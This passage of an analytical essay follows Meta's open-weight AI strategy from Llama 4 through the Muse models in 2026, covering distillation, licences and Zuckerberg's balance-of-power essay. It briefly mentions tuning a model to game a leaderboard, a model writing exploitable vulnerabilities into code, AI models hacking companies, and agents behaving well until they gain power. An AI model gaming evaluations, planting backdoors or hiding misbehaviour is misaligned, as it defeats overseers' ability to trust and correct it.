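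CTGT, a San Francisco company, got the opposite result with censorship. It trained a smaller model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each made up of a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Albergotti reports that the DeepSeek model refused or softened its answers on sensitive subjects, while the distilled model did not. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, for example, DeepSeek's model responded that there was no evidence they existed, while CTGT's model described them. CTGT studied only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. It had designed its model for financial reasoning, which is close to the checkable work that Zuckerberg recommended, so the result doesn't show that distilling general language is safe.

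If careful distillation can remove a model's politics, the nationality of the original matters less. Albergotti asks what nationality an American model has if it was distilled from a Chinese model that was itself distilled from an American one.

### Llama 4, its licence and the need for Meta

For an American model to become the standard, people had to want to use it. In January, Zuckerberg said the goal for Llama 3 was to make open source competitive with closed models, and the goal for Llama 4 was to lead. Meta released the first two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April. Patel told Zuckerberg that Maverick was 35th on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, and that comparable models from OpenAI and Google beat it on many major benchmarks.

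Zuckerberg replied that such rankings were easy to game. He said Meta's team had found it relatively easy to tune a version of Maverick to rank near the top, but the released version was not tuned this way. Meta's real benchmark, he said, was the value people got from its assistant, Meta AI. Patel objected that nobody could compare other models that way. Zuckerberg's criticism of the ranking was fair, but outsiders had no way to check the measure he preferred.

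He also said that Llama 4 was smaller and cheaper than DeepSeek's model, "in the same ballpark" on text, and ahead on images. But he excluded R1, the model that had caused the alarm, because Meta's own reasoning model wasn't out yet. The Llama series ended that April, so the promised comparison with R1 never came.

His other forecast was that open models would overtake closed ones as the most used in 2025. In April he thought this was "generally on track". The forecast is hard to test with download figures because closed models can't be downloaded. CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September, but that doesn't show whether people used open models more than closed ones. The answer also depends on whether one counts the nearly one billion monthly users Zuckerberg claimed for Meta AI, who used Llama through a product that Meta controlled.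 In January he had also predicted that Llama and open source would become the most advanced. That did not happen. In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI judged that the model still lagged behind the leading American ones.

The licence was another obstacle. Besides the rule for companies with over 700 million users, Meta required applications to display "Built with Llama" and any model trained with Llama to have a name beginning with "Llama". DeepSeek didn't follow the naming rule when it called its distilled version DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. Zuckerberg defended the terms shortly after Sam Altman announced an open model from OpenAI and mocked the 700 million rule. He said they weren't onerous, since Meta had spent billions and only wanted large cloud companies to talk to it before selling its model. He attributed the complaints to "open-source purists", but said Meta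 would reconsider if good alternatives appeared and the licence drove people away.

Good alternatives had already appeared, and R1's licence was simpler. Meta's licence conditions were probably a small nuisance for most firms. Meta still had a reason to remove them, since it wanted the whole world to adopt its standard, but it kept them to protect its bargaining position with other large companies.

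Patel asked whether Meta could stop making its own models if the open ecosystem was healthy without it. Zuckerberg wanted control over the models' size and speed, which matter a lot at Meta's scale, though he was happy to let his engineers use a rival's model for some internal tools. He also worried that other companies had opened their models only to compete with Meta and would close them again if Meta stopped releasing its own. He cited Android as an open system that had become steadily more closed once it had no real open rival.

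This fear is reasonable for companies such as OpenAI, which had preferred to keep its models closed. It applies less to DeepSeek, a smaller company that could gain users and a reputation by giving its model away. The argument also made Meta's commitment more important, because if other companies' openness depended on Meta, a reversal by Meta would do more damage than an ordinary business decision.

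### The reception in Washington

On 9 April, between the earnings call and the interview, Sarah Wynn-Williams attacked Zuckerberg's patriotism in sworn testimony to a Senate subcommittee. She had worked at Facebook from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. According to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025), she said the company had worked "hand in glove" with the Chinese Communist Party to build an $18 billion business in China. She said employees had briefed Chinese officials on AI, and drew "a straight line" from those briefings to China's development of military AI models. CBS News reported her allegation that Llama had helped DeepSeek.

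Meta spokesman Ryan Daniels called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". He said Zuckerberg had been open about his past interest in China and that Meta did not currently operate its services there.

She gave an insider's account of the company's early dealings with China, but she left more than five years before Meta released the first LLaMA, so she was less able to know what had helped DeepSeek. The straight line is also doubtful, because the Chinese military researchers behind ChatBIT needed only the weights, which were available online. Her testimony bears more on Zuckerberg's sincerity than on his argument. If he once courted Beijing for business reasons, he may have started arguing from national advantage for business reasons too, but that would not make an American standard a bad idea.

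Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had written to Zuckerberg about the LLaMA leak, took part in the hearing. Blumenthal accused Meta of spending millions on lobbying to argue that antitrust and AI regulation harm national security (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*).

The White House was more receptive. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, said that America needed "leading open models founded on American values". It said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, because some in the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

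The plan closely matched what Zuckerberg had told investors in January, but it predicted standards only in certain fields, while he had spoken of a single global standard. It said the government should create a supportive environment for open models, but it did not ask companies to release anything and left each developer to decide whether to make a model open or closed.

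## From caution to a renewed open-weight campaign, July 2025 to late 2026

A week after the White House published its plan, Zuckerberg sounded more cautious about open models than the administration did. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. He still hoped to share its benefits as broadly as possible, but he expected new safety problems and said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

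The warning was consistent with his position in 2023, when he told Fridman that anything close to superintelligence would need much more discussion. He now thought it was closer, writing that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He still did not say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. He also did not mention China or the American standard he had argued for to investors in January.

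### Why Meta closed Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a research unit that Meta had spent billions of dollars to staff and equip (Kahn, 2026). It was also Meta's first model without open weights, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, gave it 52 on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. In a post quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include "new open source models".

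Meta may have kept Muse Spark closed for safety reasons, the concern Zuckerberg raised in his July letter. Six months later, it published the weights of a later version of the same model after giving it extra safety training. Meta may have needed the time for that training, but it evidently thought it could manage any danger.

Llama 4's failure is another possible reason for withholding the weights, but a weak one, because LeCun and Pineau had argued in 2023 that openness would help Meta catch up when it was behind. The failure does explain why Meta started again with a new team. Ars Technica described the reception of the Llama models as middling, and Meta called Muse "a ground-up overhaul".

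Commercial interest is a better explanation. In 2024 Zuckerberg told Patel that deciding whether to release a model would be harder if the model became more of the product. In his letter that July, he based his case for open release partly on Meta not depending on selling access to its models. In July 2026 Meta began selling access through a service called Meta Model API. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as the first time Meta had charged for access to its models. A free copy of the weights would now compete with something Meta sold. The service opened three months after Muse Spark, but a company that plans to charge for a model has reason to withhold the weights from the start.

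In August 2026 Zuckerberg hinted at a more mundane reason for the pause, writing that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon" now that the new lab was up and running. Open releases do take extra work on licences, safety and software. He said only "some" models, which left Meta free to keep others closed.

### The July letter and article

Meta resumed campaigning for open weights in the summer of 2026. On 24 July it signed an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), along with more than 200 other companies and organisations. Without naming China, the signatories argued that America would lead by spreading AI through its factories, hospitals and farms, and that one leading model would not be enough. They accepted that developers lose control of weights after publishing them and that altered copies are hard to trace, but they thought defenders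 needed models comparable to those attackers use.

OpenAI and Google also signed, although both generally keep their most advanced models closed. Anthropic is not on the list. Signing required little of the companies, because the letter called for policymakers to avoid premature restrictions and did not commit any company to releasing anything.

Four days later the Wall Street Journal published an article by Zuckerberg (2026), *The AI Future Is for Everyone*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he argued that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence. He thought broad access would help with cybersecurity, but that governments and other institutions needed to coordinate on biological risks. On 10 August he published the full version, *The Future is for Everyone*, as an essay of about 6,500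 words on Meta's website.

### The balance-of-power argument

The essay is mainly about concentrated power, and Zuckerberg treats American leadership as one part of it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" and 16 of "open source". Zuckerberg told Axios (2026) that centralisation worried him more than any specific risk other people discussed.

He argued that even careful engineers could not build a single benevolent superintelligence, because people want different things and any one system would have to favour some of them over others. He preferred to give everyone a capable AI that pursues its owner's goals, and to let people and institutions check one another. He gave the example of a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had one, that person could win in court while being wrong, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today.

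The example makes the argument look stronger than it is, because two lawyers meet on equal terms in front of a judge. In computer security, a defender has to find and close every hole, while an attacker needs only one. Zuckerberg expected AI to make most code verifiably secure eventually. As an interim measure, he proposed that leading labs lend engineers to the government and give it early copies of models still in training, so that it could repair critical systems before the public got access to the models.

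Zuckerberg had fewer answers on biological weapons. He admitted that history is little guide to how likely an attack is, and wrote that society should adjust its strategy if harmful cases began to appear. Developers can adjust in this way while they host a model themselves, but not once they have published its weights.

Most of his plan does not require open weights. He wanted to reach billions of people through a personal agent run by Meta, with a free version and a private mode that even Meta could not see into. Open weights would add independence from Meta, which matters if Meta is one of the institutions that people need to check. As another check on the company, he proposed that its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This proposal was more specific than anything he said in 2023. But he acknowledged that Meta is a founder-controlled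 company, and a founder with voting control can replace the directors.

### What he wrote about American leadership

Zuckerberg named China only twice in the essay, both times to say that it builds power plants and other infrastructure quickly. Elsewhere he wrote of "geopolitical rivals" and "foreign labs".

Zuckerberg thought companies copied one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead was "incredibly valuable". In 2024 he had thought a lead of six or eight months was realistic. He wanted the United States to build power supply and data centres faster and to keep its export controls on chips, which he said had slowed foreign labs. He thought delaying American releases by even a month could put the lead at risk, though he allowed that a lab with a longer lead might spend more time on new dangers.

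He also wanted the US and its allies to lead in open models, which he expected to make up a large share of the AI people use. He complained that foreign labs had an advantage because American labs had to comply with many more restrictions on training data, and he asked the US government to reduce those restrictions. But he opposed restricting foreign open models, arguing that this would leave people with worse AI and put the technology in fewer hands.

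Much of this matches what he told Patel in April 2025. He had said then that export controls were working, but now he recommended keeping them. He still wanted the leading AI systems to "encode our values".

The larger change is that the essay omits his 2025 warning that a Chinese model might write vulnerabilities into code for its government to exploit. He had not called for a ban in 2025, so the two positions do not contradict each other. Still, anyone who takes the warning seriously would expect some limit, for instance on the models that electric utilities use. He relied on competition instead, arguing that people will choose American open models if those are the best. That may work for most users, but it does little to protect a company that prefers the cheapest model or never discovers the flaw. Meta also had an interest in the question, since rules against Chinese open weights could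 easily be extended to its own.

### Slowing a rival that can download the model

Zuckerberg wanted to spread American AI as widely as possible and to slow America's rivals. Open weights put these aims in conflict. A Chinese lab can download an American model on the day of its release, which gives away the two-month lead and weakens export controls. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, expected developers in China to use the company's next large open model and welcomed their use of it.

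The essay's discussion of criminals provides a good reply. Zuckerberg wrote that defenders with more computing power can get much more intelligence out of the same model. The same should hold between countries. A company with enough chips to run 10,000 copies of an agent will get more done than one that can run 100, even if both use identical weights. On this view, America can share the model because it restricts exports of the chips, so export controls and open releases are parts of the same policy.

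This argument is coherent, but it holds only while America has more computing power, and Zuckerberg himself thought China was building energy capacity faster. It also fails for uses that need few chips, such as fine-tuning a model to answer military questions.

Releasing a model's weights some time after its closed version can ease the conflict further. Meta was already offering Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model when Zuckerberg published the essay on 10 August, and it released the weights on 15 October. Whether or not Meta planned the delay, it was about as long as the lead he considered so valuable.

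Chinese labs also had little to gain from Meta's open models in 2026, because their own were stronger. That removes most of the danger for now, but it would return if Meta achieved Zuckerberg's stated goal of making American open models the best in the world.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation raises the same problem for closed models, because it lets a lab benefit from computing that a rival paid for without obtaining the weights. By August 2026, distillation had become a political dispute. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of the practice. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had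 lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation and Chinese open models.

The July letter, whose signatories included OpenAI and Meta, had taken a middle position. It defended distillation as an ordinary technique, but described unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models as a legitimate concern and called for targeted rules. Zuckerberg went further in his essay, where he wanted to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He made no exception for closed models or foreign labs, so the principle, taken literally, protects DeepSeek as much as an American startup.

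His reason was that the US could not lead "if we restrict ourselves". This is somewhat persuasive, since Chinese labs may ignore an American rule that American labs would have to obey. But he did not discuss the option of the government and the companies acting only against foreign distillers, for example by closing their accounts. He also dropped the precautions he had recommended to Patel, such as distilling only subjects with checkable answers and filtering the code.

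Meta trailed its rivals, so it stood to gain more than they did from the freedom to distil other companies' models. But competitors could use the same freedom to copy the closed models that Meta had begun to sell.

### How critics received the essay

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, objected to building superintelligence at all. AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. He asked Chan and Ortutay why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable, and called for governments to arrange a pause.

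His objection exposes a weak step in the essay. A balance of power among billions of agents protects people only if each agent does what its owner wants. Zuckerberg argued that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinise them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". Wide use is some evidence that a product behaves well in ordinary conditions. But people also trust products with faults they haven't noticed, and an agent might behave well until it gains more power or faces an unusual task.

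Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg about openness while calling him "annoyingly out of touch on his best day". Lane thought shared access to open models would help protect voting and benefits systems from AI-assisted hacking. But he said that if everyone used AI designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if the models were fully open. He wanted support for open models that did not depend on corporate interests. Zuckerberg's own argument against centralisation therefore also applies to Meta, because a world that relies on one company's open models is still centralised.

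Journalists focused on Meta's motives. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggested that the company was trying to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that openness gave it a political argument for government support. PPC Land noted that Zuckerberg never mentioned advertising, which pays for most of what Meta does. He had been more candid in 2023 and 2024, when he explained at length how Meta would profit from openness.

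### The models Meta released

Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights distilled from Muse Spark, on the same day as the essay. Glimmer can run on a powerful laptop, and its Apache 2.0 licence places almost no restrictions on commercial use. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives it a score of 35, compared with 14 for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous open release. But Qwen3.6 27B, a slightly smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 38.

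Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. A post by the software project PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), identifies it as the model Zuckerberg had promised in August. It has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each piece of text. Meta reported in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model additional safety training and that the model met its thresholds for release. Zuckerberg had conceded to Patel in 2024 that people with the weights can undo such training.

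The claim in Meta's title was accurate but narrow. Aleinikov (2026), in *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*, compared it with two Chinese open models on the Artificial Analysis index:

| Model | Developer | Score | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 45 | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 44 | $2.00 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 39 | $0.84 |

Meta's model was cheaper to run than GLM 5.3, mainly because it wrote about half as much text to finish a task. In Meta's own tests, it led both Chinese models at using software tools but trailed them in coding. It was well ahead of other Western models. On the day Meta released it, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed an Nvidia model, with a score of 26, as the leading American open-weight model.

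Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had shrunk by roughly half. He wrote that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert favours open models, and his newsletter signed the July letter, but even by his estimate the leading open models were still Chinese 21 months after DeepSeek-R1.

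Meta also brought back licence conditions. Products built on Muse Spark Open must display the model's name, and companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Meta once their revenue passes $20 million. Kimi K3 has a similar threshold, but Aleinikov found that GLM 5.3 was practically unrestricted for companies with revenue below $10 billion. Zuckerberg had told Patel that Meta would reconsider its terms if they drove people to good alternatives. Meta did so for its small model, Glimmer, but much less for Muse Spark Open.

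Meanwhile, Meta kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to Kitson, Wang said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasted this with Zuckerberg's remark that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The policy and the remark are compatible, since customers outside the lab can use a closed model, unlike a secret one. But a closed model leaves Meta in control, and people who download its weaker model do not get equal power.

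The gap is large. On 27 October Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of its index, so scores are lower and can't be compared with earlier ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 each scored 32, the highest among models with published weights, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but its weights were not yet available. More of the tests in the new version are private and therefore harder to train for, which may explain part of the gap.

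In November Meta added Muse Ember, a small, cheap model offered through its paid service and its own coding tool. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) puts Ember three points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and eight below Muse Wonder. Wang's explanation covers only Meta's most advanced technology, so it does not explain why Meta kept Ember closed, and revenue is the likelier reason.
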